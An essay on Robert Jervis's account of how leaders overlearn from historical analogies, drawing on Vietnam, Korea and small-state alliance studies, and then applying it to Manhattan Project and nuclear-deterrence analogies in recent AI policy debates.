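# Robert Jervis on learning too much from history, and nuclear analogies for AI

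## How decision-makers learn from history, according to Jervis

Robert Jervis (1940–2021) was an American political scientist who studied how national leaders misread one another. In chapter 6 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that decision-makers draw lessons from a few vivid events, pay little attention to the causes of those events, and apply the lessons too widely. He had wars and diplomatic crises in mind. Others have applied his argument to artificial intelligence, which people often discuss by analogy with the history of nuclear weapons.

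Jervis grew up during the early Cold War. In *Psychology and Security* he later wondered whether party loyalty had shaped his first opinions on foreign policy, since he was a Democrat when Democrats were looking for reasons to criticize a Republican administration. He taught at Harvard, UCLA and Columbia, and Columbia's school of international affairs (SIPA) lists books by him on nuclear strategy, deterrence and intelligence failures. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes him as a realist, meaning he thought the lack of any government above states creates problems of its own. Unlike many realists, he insisted that leaders act on their perceptions of a rival, whether or not those are accurate. His 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, argues for that view at length, using laboratory psychology and European diplomatic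 history. He added a preface to the 2017 edition on the psychological research of the intervening forty years.

### Historical analogy and the Munich example

A historical analogy is an inference that a present situation that resembles a past one in some respects will also resemble it in others. Munich is the standard example. In September 1938, the British and French prime ministers, Neville Chamberlain and Édouard Daladier, agreed there that Hitler could annex the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Hitler occupied Prague in March 1939 and invaded Poland that September. A politician who calls a later dispute "another Munich" observes one similarity, such as a dictator demanding a neighbor's territory, and infers a second, that the dictator will respond to any concession by demanding more.

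As The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* points out in connection with Ukraine, anyone who draws the Munich analogy assumes that the factors that settled the outcome in 1938 are present again, and that the differences, such as Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons, are unimportant. That position might be defensible, but it is much harder to defend than the bare remark that the situation is like Munich. The usual lesson of Munich is also cruder than it needs to be. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* objects that people present it as a choice between appeasement and resistance, when a government could combine the two, and assume that appeasement fails whatever the circumstances.

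Jervis's own objection, made eight years before the book, is about probability. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) observed that Hitler's career does not change the chance that a given state now faces an aggressor it must meet with force. He declined to argue over whether Munich fitted any particular crisis. Nor, he noted, did *Mein Kampf* make the next aggressor more likely to announce his plans; if anything, it made him less likely to. Yet statesmen who remember the 1930s are quicker to see such aggressors and such announcements in ambiguous evidence. Hitler's career did give a diplomat who in 1930 believed such rulers no longer existed good reason to think again by 1939. But a single case is poor evidence of how common such rulers are, which is what the diplomat needs to know when the next adversary's intentions are unclear.

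### From an event to an expectation

The chapter assumes that people tend to see what they expect to see, and that this tendency is stronger when the evidence is more ambiguous. In 1968 Jervis supported this premise with an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people playing cards, some with the colors reversed, so that a spade might be red. Subjects needed a longer look to identify the odd cards and at first sometimes took them for ordinary ones. Once a subject had correctly recognized one red spade, though, he identified other odd cards much faster. Similarly, Hans Toch and Richard Schulte found that advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginning students did. The training had changed what the students were ready to see, but Jervis added that nobody could say which group saw the pictures more accurately.

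Jervis argues that a war or a crisis has much the same effect on a statesman. He wrote on page 217 of the book that what people learn from key events helps determine "the images that shape the interpretation of incoming information". *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015), a study of analogies in the "War on Terror", quotes this passage.

Sometimes the image is of a particular country. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian and then German leader, fought three wars in the years before 1871, the last against France. Afterward he mainly wanted to keep what Germany had won, but for at least ten years most European statesmen still believed he had aggressive plans. Jervis thought their mistake was understandable, because the maneuvers Bismarck used to keep the peace looked a lot like the ones he had used to prepare for war. The evidence fit either interpretation, and the statesmen chose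 the aggressive one because they remembered the wars.

In other cases, decision-makers use a past event as an analogy for a conflict between different parties. When President Truman heard in June 1950 that North Korea had invaded the South, he first thought of Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931. Jervis emphasizes that the analogy came before any careful analysis of Korea, so it could color the analysis that followed. Truman might as easily have recalled a nineteenth-century European war in which the United States had no stake, which would have suggested staying out.

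### Outcomes without causes

Jervis concludes that decision-makers learn how an event turned out without paying much attention to why, so the lessons they draw are superficial and overgeneralized. They also do not compare several analogies before settling on one. Both points appear in the chapter's summary on pages 281 and 282, which is included in Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, a set of page-by-page extracts for students at a US Air Force strategy school. E-International Relations, citing Jervis, describes the error as mistaking the salient features of an event for the significant ones. In the story of Munich, the conference and the concession are salient. The state of British and German rearmament in 1938 is much less so, but any serious explanation of why the concession failed would have to deal with it.

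People go directly from the result to a rule that they should repeat what worked and avoid what failed. Norway did both within a generation. It stayed out of the First World War even though its sympathies lay with the Allies. Jervis cites the political scientist Annette Baker Fox, who found that this success made Norwegians confident they could stay out of the next war too, although vital aspects of the two situations were different. Germany invaded in April 1940, and the failure of neutrality became an important reason for Norway's decision to join NATO. Joining may well have been wise, but Norwegians abandoned neutrality because it had failed, just as they had kept it in the 1930s because it had worked before.

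The rule misleads most obviously when conditions have changed, as they had for Norway. But it can mislead even when they haven't, because a good outcome is weak evidence of a good policy. Jervis says (p. 232, in Domsalla's extract) that after a success people give little thought to the policy's downsides, whether another policy might have worked better, or whether it succeeded by luck and could just as easily have failed. He adds (p. 278) that they then apply a notably successful policy to a whole range of later situations. Failure is likewise weak evidence of a bad policy, since a government can choose the best policy available and still lose. Its successors would be wrong to rule that policy out forever.

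In the 1968 article Jervis applied this point to Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler when Chamberlain was wrong. Churchill fitted ambiguous evidence to his existing beliefs, as Chamberlain did, and did not consider with an open mind whether the appeasers could better explain each German action. Jervis wrote that the evidence available at the time may support the view that later proves false as much as the correct one, or even more. Someone who studies the 1930s to learn how to judge adversaries, and so copies Churchill, may be copying a man whose beliefs happened to suit the case.

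Jervis argues on page 236 that experience does not correct these habits because international politics offers too little practice. People judge distances and solid objects well because they test their judgments constantly and find out at once when they are wrong. A statesman, by contrast, draws lessons from a few cases and has few chances to check them.

Overlearning is a convenient name for the error of drawing a stronger or wider lesson from a past event than its causes justify. Jervis does not use the word in his 1968 discussion of analogies, and in the 1976 summary he calls the lessons overgeneralized.

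### The events from which people learn most

Jervis thinks that people remember past cases for reasons other than how closely they match the present one. If he is right, overlearning is a bigger problem than it would be if people learned from the closest match. According to Domsalla, he names four influences on page 239. An event does more to shape a person's later perceptions if he lived through it, if he was then a young adult or new to his career, and if it mattered a great deal to him or to his country. It does less if he knows many other international events that suggest different readings.

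The list had changed somewhat since Jervis's 1968 article. There he gave history about three pages, as one of three sources of a statesman's ideas about other states, alongside the politics of his own country and his personal and professional background. He listed five influences on the statesman's choice of analogy: how many similar cases he knew, how much the event had mattered to his political system, how deeply he had been involved, how well the analogy fitted his other beliefs, and whether he lacked alternatives. The book adds early adulthood as a separate influence and drops the fit with other beliefs.

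Firsthand experience affects the content of a lesson as well as its strength. Jervis suggested that an official who worked on getting American troops into South Korea would remember the Korean War differently from one who had considered using nuclear weapons there or one who had drafted messages to the Chinese. The effect is greater when events prove the person right, and probably greater still when many people had told him he was wrong. Jervis's example is Anthony Eden, who left the British government in 1938 because of his views and saw events bear him out. Jervis thought this made Eden, as prime minister in the 1950s, more likely to see a Hitler in any foreign leader he quarreled with, including Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

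An event that people live through early in adult life can affect a whole generation at once and keep shaping how its members interpret later events. Mumford lists this "generational effect" among Jervis's explanations and illustrates it with the Americans who came of political age during the Vietnam War. He also uses the journalist Bob Woodward's account of the weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to show that people who share a memory can draw different lessons from it. President Bush took from Vietnam a fear of losing public support. His secretary of state, Colin Powell, took a warning against fighting without a coherent strategic plan. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, remembered the pauses in the bombing and wanted to avoid repeating them.

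The last major war influences statesmen more than earlier wars do, because even those who had no part in directing it know it at first hand. Generals are proverbially prepared to fight the last war, and Jervis remarked that diplomats may be prepared to avoid it. He reversed the philosopher George Santayana's maxim about forgetting the past: "Those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes." Many people in Britain and France, for example, believed that the First World War had resulted largely from misunderstanding and that farsighted, unwarlike diplomacy could have prevented it. That belief partly explains their response to Hitler, and the failure of that response partly explains how Western governments saw Russia and China after 1945.

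People also tend to neglect what happened to others, because they judge an event's importance by how it affected them or their own country. Yet Belgium's experience is as good a test as Norway's of whether neutrality protects a small state, and a Norwegian who considers both has two cases to learn from instead of one. Jervis thought Americans were especially prone to this neglect because, with a comparatively short history of international politics, they might rely heavily on the few great events that had mattered to the United States.

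The natural remedy is to know more cases. Jervis noted, following Henry Kissinger, that statesmen were slow to see the danger in Napoleon because they had dealt only with rulers who wanted to adjust the European order, never with one who wanted to overthrow it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001), which cites Jervis on perception, argues that people form their sense of how the world works from a very small sample: their defining adult experience and the latest event that seems comparable. It adds that policymakers who know history at least have more cases to think with. Jervis wrote that people who are aware of several possibilities may be less likely to seize on one analogy too early.

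He did not think reading would be enough, and in 1968 he proposed some safeguards. Decision-makers should say in advance what evidence would count against their beliefs, so that they can recognize a surprise. They should also have people around them who are trying to prove an unpopular view and preferably believe it. He argued that in 1962 only an analyst determined to show that the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely to notice that several ships bound for Cuba had unusually large hatches and were riding high in the water. This meant that their cargo was bulky but light, and it was unlikely to be anything except missiles. Jervis admitted that such safeguards take resources from other work and increase quarreling inside a government.

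### A "shortcut to rationality"

None of this is advice to stop using analogies. On page 220 Jervis calls them a "shortcut to rationality" because they give a busy person quick access to what earlier events revealed. Mumford describes the phrase as approving, and it is, but in the next sentence, which Domsalla excerpts, Jervis adds that analogies also obscure how the present case differs from the past one.

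The approving half of Jervis's view rests on an argument he made in 1968. Nobody can interpret facts without some prior theory, and a person who revised his theory at every awkward observation would never hold one long enough to use it. Jervis gave the example of the astronomer Lalande, who noticed in 1795 that a star had apparently moved, judged this unreasonable and crossed out the observation, and so missed the planet Neptune. Jervis warned against condemning him too quickly, since scientists who chased every anomaly would make no progress either. He still thought that scholars and statesmen err more often by clinging to established views than by giving them up too easily. But his argument makes overlearning harder to prove, because a critic would have to show that a leader gave a precedent more weight than the evidence available to him justified, not only that he reasoned from it and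 turned out to be wrong.

Jervis also saw that present policy might shape how people read the past. He conceded in a footnote to the 1968 article that analogies are not "unmoved movers". Americans' beliefs about why their country had gone to war in 1917 may have made them isolationist in the 1920s and 1930s, or their isolationism may have shaped the histories they wrote of 1917. He found it difficult to tell how much each had contributed. In the book he gave a clearer example, which appears in Domsalla's extract from page 222. The US Air Force was committed to its independence and to a mission that would justify it, so one could have predicted that it would learn little from the Second World War about the limits of strategic bombing.

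Eden's case is hard to interpret. During the Suez crisis of 1956, he wrote to President Eisenhower that Nasser's seizure of the canal was the opening move in a planned campaign to drive Western influence out of the Arab countries, and that waiting for proof of Nasser's intentions would repeat the mistake of 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland. Jervis had explained such comparisons by Eden's career, because the 1930s had proved him right. Mumford reads the letter as a deliberate attempt to win American support for military action. If so, Eden was using the analogy strategically, choosing a precedent to promote a policy he already preferred. He may have been both sincere and calculating, and a letter written to persuade an ally is poor evidence of which came first. Later scholars have tried to separate sincere from strategic uses of analogy by looking at what leaders said in private.

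## Does the evidence support Jervis?

Officials' internal memos and private notes are better evidence of what they believed than Eden's letter, and there are many from 1965, when the United States decided to fight a large war in Vietnam. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) used declassified records and interviews with former officials to study those decisions. He asked whether leaders reason from historical analogies or only use them to justify policies.

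### Three precedents for Vietnam

Khong concluded that officials did reason from analogies, and he divided that reasoning into six tasks. Officials use an analogy to define the situation, assess the stakes and find a possible response. They also use it to judge how likely each option is to succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries. Someone who compared South Vietnam with Czechoslovakia in 1938, for example, was treating the war as one state's aggression against another rather than a civil war, and putting the stakes close to those of a world war.

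Different precedents imply different answers on these six points, so Khong could compare those answers with what the government did. By July 1965 President Johnson could withdraw, keep the roughly 75,000 American troops already in Vietnam, or send many more. He could also call up the reserves or bomb North Vietnam without restraint. He raised the number of troops to 125,000, with more to follow, but did not call up the reserves and kept limits on the bombing.

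Munich helps explain why Johnson did not withdraw, but not why he rejected harsher options, which would also have counted as standing firm. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued for getting out by citing Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, but he failed to persuade Johnson. Korea fits Johnson's choice best. Officials inferred from the Korean War that American troops could stop a communist state from conquering its neighbor. They also remembered that China had entered that war in late 1950 as American forces approached its border. A president with Korea in mind would therefore fight, but avoid steps that might bring China in. Khong similarly explains the earlier choice of gradual bombing over a heavier air campaign.

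This is good evidence for Jervis, because a president who only wanted an excuse for war could have used Munich, while Korea explains the particular kind of war Johnson chose. It isn't conclusive, because Johnson had reasons to fear China besides its intervention in Korea in 1950, including its nuclear test in October 1964. He also wanted Congress to pass his domestic program, and calling up the reserves would have put that at risk.

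The private record suggests that Johnson sincerely believed the Munich analogy. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note he scribbled to himself during the deliberations: "To give in = another Munich." He wasn't trying to persuade anyone with it. His old friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but Johnson did not change his mind. Khong also points out that the lesson of Munich depends on the assumption that Hitler would have stopped if Britain had been firmer, which nobody can check. People who use the analogy can therefore assume whatever outcome they expect.

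### Small states after the world wars

Khong studied one government deciding about one war. Reiter (1994), in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, tested a similar idea on the small powers of the twentieth century. He drew on Jervis, among other works, and on research into how organizations learn. He proposed that states learn mainly from very large events and draw simple lessons about which policies work and which fail. He therefore expected a small power to keep its policy from the last world war, whether neutrality or alliance, if it had done well, and to switch to the other if it had done badly. For example, a state that had done badly out of neutrality would look for a great-power ally in the peace that followed.

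To test this, he needed rules for judging success and failure. He counted neutrality as a failure if another state invaded, since staying out of war is the main reason to be neutral. For alliances, he compared the population a state lost in the war with the population it gained in the settlement, a measure he admitted was crude. If a state wanted a great-power ally and could not find one, he counted it as preferring alliance. He sampled each state's policy at intervals because a government's policy in one year depends heavily on its policy the year before, so counting every year would have exaggerated the amount of independent evidence.

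Reiter tested his prediction against balance-of-threat theory, Stephen Walt's argument that states form alliances in response to whichever state most threatens them. A small power's own experience in the previous world war was a very powerful predictor of its choice. The level of threat had only marginal effects, possibly in the opposite direction to the one Walt's theory predicts.

Two of Reiter's tests show that conditions other than learning mattered, but only marginally. Each compares how well a statistical model fits the cases with and without certain variables, and a larger number means that leaving them out worsens the fit more. When Reiter dropped four variables from the full model, the result was 5.39, which chance alone would produce more than one time in five. When he dropped all seven variables other than the two measures of learning, the result was 14.8, just significant at the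 usual 5 percent level. In *Crucible of Beliefs*, the book that grew out of this work, Reiter (1996) concludes that leaders ignore the level of threat, a somewhat stronger claim than those figures support.

The founding of NATO is the clearest illustration. Reiter asks why Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway joined when Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland did not. All six had tried to stay neutral in the Second World War, and Germany had invaded the three that joined. Other scholars had suggested that the new distribution of power after 1945 made states more inclined to form alliances. Reiter replies that this might explain why alliances became more common, but not why some small states joined and others didn't. Location is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because Belgium lay on the way to France in both 1940 and 1949, and the same exposure could have caused both the invasion and the alliance.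 Reiter's model includes geography, but a few variables are unlikely to capture everything that makes a country worth invading.

Some cases don't fit the theory. Belgium was invaded as a neutral in 1914 and allied with France after the war, as the theory predicts, but it gave up the alliance in 1936, mainly for domestic reasons. Nearly all the states that did not behave as predicted were non-democracies, a pattern Reiter called curious.

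Reiter's results show that states learn from their own wars. They don't by themselves show that states overlearn, because a government whose neutrality has just failed has good reason to doubt neutrality. The better evidence of overlearning is that threat made so little difference to their choices. Reiter also notes that a state would get a less biased lesson by studying the experience of all the small powers, provided it was relevant to its own. This is close to Jervis's complaint that people neglect what happened to others.

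The evidence is weaker for the idea that vividness gives an event its influence. Reiter cites several psychological studies that did not find vivid information more persuasive than dull information, and some that found firsthand experience affects behavior more than secondhand experience. A war may shape a generation because people lived through it and it mattered to them, and the vividness of their memories may add little.

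### Belief and strategic use

The main objection to Jervis's argument is that leaders settle on a policy and then look for a precedent. E-International Relations describes political actors who reason in reverse like this and sometimes also rewrite the history. After the Vietnam War, Americans who favored intervention retold it as a war the United States could have won, which let them draw the lesson that the public should support the troops and stay the course.

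The 2017 crisis over North Korea's missiles shows why the suspicion is reasonable. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) published an article on the precedents foreign-policy thinkers were proposing. Graham Allison of Harvard saw a slow-motion Cuban missile crisis. Robert Litwak agreed, but also thought of Europe in 1914. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations, instead cited Nazi naval threats in 1941. Bolton had long favored a hard line on North Korea, so it is hard to believe that the 1941 analogy led him to it.

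In *Learning and foreign policy*, a review of the research, Jack Levy (1994) explains why such cases are so hard to settle. He treats learning as a change in someone's beliefs, or in their confidence in those beliefs, that results from interpreting experience. The new belief may be wrong, and policy may stay the same because the leader lacks the power to act on it. Policy can also change without learning, for instance when a new party takes office. If a leader cites Munich and then sends troops, an earlier preference may explain both, which would make the link between them spurious. A leader can be both sincere and strategic. One who really did learn from Munich will use it to persuade others, and one who repeats a convenient comparison for long enough may come to believe it.

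The best evidence therefore concerns timing. If a leader drew the lesson before he had a view on the present dispute, he did not invent it for the occasion. It also helps to know whether he used the same precedent in private, whether he changed it to suit his listeners, and whether he kept to it when it was inconvenient. Johnson's note meets the privacy test but not the timing test, because by 1965 he had been committed to South Vietnam for some time. Truman's recollection of Manchuria does better on timing because the invasion of Korea surprised him, but he described his thoughts years later, in his memoirs. Reiter's design avoids some of the difficulty, because a small state does not choose whether Germany invades it.

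An experiment can avoid more of this problem. Reiter also cites a 1981 study by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, *Seeing the Past in the Present*, in which students advised on an imaginary crisis where a large country threatened a small one. Some read a version with incidental details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees escaping in boxcars. Others read a version that recalled Vietnam, with refugees fleeing in small boats. The details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention. The students had no policy to promote and did not know that there was another version. Their situation differed from a president's, and an imaginary crisis has no lobbyists or intelligence reports, but the study does show that a reminder of the past can change a recommendation.

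### When a resemblance is superficial

Boxcars are obviously a superficial resemblance, but in real disputes people disagree about which resemblances are superficial. Jervis offered no exact way to decide. The psychologist Dedre Gentner supplied one in 1983 with structure-mapping theory, her general theory of analogy. She distinguishes the attributes of a thing, such as being hot or yellow, from relations between things, such as one attracting another. In her theory, people draw an analogy by matching the things in one situation with the things in another and applying the relations from the first situation to the second.

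Gentner's best-known example compares an atom to the solar system, with the nucleus as the sun and the electrons as the planets. The claims that carry over are that the center attracts the smaller bodies, that they revolve around it, and that the attraction helps cause the revolving. Attributes such as the sun's heat and color do not carry over. Gentner argued that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system to isolated ones, and she called this preference systematicity. On this account, surface similarity is likeness in attributes, and structural similarity is likeness in the relations that produced the outcome.

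One can therefore test a historical analogy by listing the causes of the earlier result and looking for a counterpart to each in the present case. Ball did much the same for Korea and Vietnam in October 1964. In Korea, he wrote, the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate, beside a stable government whose soldiers were willing to fight, against an army that had openly crossed a border. South Vietnam had a series of weak governments and faced an insurgency supplied by infiltration. Korea was therefore a poor guide to the chances of success in Vietnam, because most of what had made intervention work was missing. It was still a fairly good guide to the dangers, because China bordered North Vietnam as it bordered North Korea, and the fear of Chinese intervention applied to both wars.

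Gentner and her colleagues also studied which stories people remember. In one story, a hunter attacks a hawk, his arrow misses for lack of feathers, and the hawk gives him some of hers in return for a promise to leave hawks alone. A later story had the same plot, but with a country that sells computers to a neighbor whose missiles had missed. Others had a bird and a hunter but a different plot. New stories reminded people of old ones mainly when the characters and objects were alike. But when asked which pairs made good analogies, the same people favored those with matching plots. This supports Jervis's claim that people choose precedents for poor reasons, and suggests that they can often recognize a weak analogy when asked to judge it.

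People do not always choose analogies so badly. The psychologists Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar found that newspaper writers covering Quebec's 1995 independence referendum took most of their analogies from outside politics, from subjects with little surface likeness to the referendum. E-International Relations notes that people sometimes search carefully and sometimes rely on shortcuts, and that cognitive psychology does not explain which they will do.

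### Neustadt and May's remedy

If people are better at judging analogies than at choosing them, it makes sense to require them to judge the ones they use. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Truman's White House, and the historian Ernest May proposed a routine for this. Before discussing what to do, officials list what is known, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone brings up a precedent, they write down how it resembles the present case and how it differs. One of the book's examples, Korea in June 1950, shows how the lists can help.

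On the first weekend of the Korean War, Truman knew that North Korean troops and tanks had crossed the 38th parallel in strength and that the South Koreans were retreating. He did not know whether the South could hold, whether another attack would follow elsewhere, or what China would do. He and his advisers presumed that Moscow was behind the invasion and that other attacks would follow if it succeeded. Soviet records opened in the 1990s show that they were partly right about Moscow. Stalin had approved the plan, but the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, had pressed him to do so.

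Truman's precedents were Japan's attack on Manchuria, Italy's on Ethiopia and Germany's annexation of Austria, all in the 1930s. Korea looked similar because a stronger army had attacked a weaker neighbor, and an international organization had to decide whether to respond.

The differences are harder to see. In the 1930s great powers attacked directly, while North Korea was a small state with a nuclear-armed patron. The League of Nations had failed to stop any of the three, but in 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the UN Security Council and could not veto action. American troops were close by in Japan. The 38th parallel was also a recent border. Ellis (2026) recounts in *The United States and the Causes of War* that Soviet forces entered the northern half of Korea, then a Japanese colony, only in August 1945. Five years later each Korean government claimed the whole country, so the war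 was partly a civil war.

None of this shows that Truman was wrong to defend the South. The 1930s precedents are a reasonable argument for reversing an invasion, but they don't help decide whether to then conquer the invader, as the United States tried to do that autumn when its forces crossed the parallel and drove north. Ellis counts the failure to deter China from entering the war as a separate American failure, one that led to a new round of fighting. With "What will China do?" on the list of unclear matters since June, someone might have asked it again before the crossing.

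People can write the lists to support what they already believe. In June 1965, Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, compared the French position in Vietnam in 1954 with the American one and found the differences reassuring. France had fought a colonial war with a divided public at home, and he thought neither was true of the United States. He had followed something like the routine and kept the view he started with. Bundy gave less attention to whether the Vietnamese communists had the same advantages over the Americans as over the French, which would be the main question under Gentner's theory. Neustadt and May drew their advice from cases they taught at Harvard, and well-chosen cases cannot establish that governments that use the lists make better decisions than those that don't.

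Even a leader who chooses a precedent carelessly may arrive at a good policy. E-International Relations gives the example of President Kennedy, who had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* shortly before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Tuchman argued that Europe's leaders took the risks that led to war in 1914 because they did not foresee how long and costly it would be. Historians have since rejected that account, but it was arguably one reason Kennedy avoided military action. Conversely, the French built the Maginot Line on a sound reading of the First World War, in which defenders had a decisive advantage on the Western Front, but changes in military technology then made the lesson a bad one. Jervis explains why people are likely to misuse precedents, which is a reason to examine any analogy they offer. To show that a particular analogy is false, a critic still has to compare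 the causes in the two cases.

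## The Manhattan Project and Cold War race as models for AI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress on China, proposed "a Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) gives few details of the proposal. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the defense secretary would give the project a priority rating for supplies. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said the commission had largely left that to the executive branch. He also mentioned the space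 race and the Apollo program. The commission seems to have borrowed the Manhattan Project's urgency and public money more than its organization.

The commission's next list, USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), opens with a plan to merge the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions. Each list follows the order of its report's chapters, so the change in the first item may mean little.

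When President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". His order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Energy Department to combine supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI agents into a research platform, with companies and universities as partners. This is quite different from a race to AGI. The department had 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one problem, if the money was available. The Manhattan Project had one product, whereas the order asks for a list of at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields from fusion to biotechnology. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the goal as doubling the productivity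 and impact of American research.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose an AI Manhattan Project, but they also draw on nuclear history. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that if one country tried to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after a first strike. Under MAIM, a government that saw a rival making a bid for dominance would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to bombing data centers. Because every government would expect this response, none would make the bid.

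Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so its weapons have to survive that attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) instead has a state attack before its rival finishes building an AI, which requires the rival's data centers to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, concede this difference. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical", base their argument on the features of AI, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force.

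That analogy is better but less reassuring. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and more determined weapons program. A government whose data center had been bombed might likewise hide the next one. Hendrycks and Khoja think hiding one would be hard, because the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily.

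Critics also doubt that governments could tell when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this objection, and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares the problem to detecting the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from that test on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still did not believe it had happened. A superintelligence would leave no such trace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would give states a reason to accept inspection. The first point is true but doesn't help them much, because a plan that depends on striking at the right moment suffers more from poor visibility than most.

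Wildeford questions the parallel with MAD in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney argue that retaliation would be less reliable than under MAD and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because a state is deterred by the prospect of losing its project. They also quote a harder objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, that a state that gives in to the threat loses its project too, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim in reply that nobody would race, only that the threat would make racing slower and more expensive and would expose a state that raced anyway.

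Other RAND researchers want to avoid both racing and sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr does not find the threat behind MAIM credible and proposes mutual restraint and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens rather than try to win the race or slow it.

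Nuclear weapons also bear on AI directly, apart from any analogy, because the countries racing to build it already have them. James Fearon makes this argument in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He doubts that AGI would let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single attack. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, a country that came second in AI would still be too dangerous to invade, and both the racers and the supporters of MAIM overestimate the advantage of winning. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that a government might attack anyway if it merely believed a rival was about to gain such a capability. That is close to Jervis's view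 of perception. The volume cites Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safe make others less safe, but not his work on historical analogies.

### Su and Jia's application of Jervis

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, cite Jervis's 1976 book in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), an article for a Peking University journal, along with Khong on Vietnam and Gentner's theory of analogy. They grant that AI and nuclear technology have much in common, including civilian and military uses, the potential for catastrophe, and an era of great-power rivalry. But they think people who reason from these similarities make two errors.

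The "disruptive technology" error is to treat AI and nuclear technology as alike because each stands out from the other technologies of its time. Su and Jia call this an analogy based on a similarity of difference. Two technologies can be exceptional in different ways, so the label "disruptive" is little help in working out how either one spreads or what could control it. Their table, shortened here, lists three differences.

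| | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Centralized, with a limited range of uses | Relies on open source and spreads more easily |
| Risk | The dangers are known, but regulators may not know where they are | Neither regulators nor anyone else can foresee the dangers or where they will arise |
| Control | A central authority | Many overlapping institutions that differ between countries |

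Su and Jia expect the error to do practical harm. Governments that think of AI as the new bomb will treat it as a security matter and restrict open-source work that would have improved it. They will also put so much money into AI that they may miss the next important technology.

People who make the "Cold War" error treat the United States and China as the new United States and Soviet Union, and overlook companies, international bodies and every other country. Su and Jia point out that the Cuban missile crisis helped push governments into nuclear agreements, while AI has had no comparable crisis. They also warn that talk of a treaty to stop AI from spreading could backfire. Countries that are behind would remember how the nuclear non-proliferation treaty restricted latecomers and would hurry to develop AI before anyone could stop them.

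Their example of a bad policy resulting from this error is the US export rule of January 2025, which they describe as cutting China, Russia and North Korea off from advanced AI chips, model weights and cloud services. (A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.) They argue that a blockade pushes its target to make its own chips, and that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, shows that the policy is futile. The case is weaker than they suggest. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it, and the main American limits on chip sales to China date from October 2022. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on Nvidia chips designed to meet those limits, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip bans were a bigger problem for the company than money.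 Su and Jia themselves accept that DeepSeek may not have broken through the blockade.

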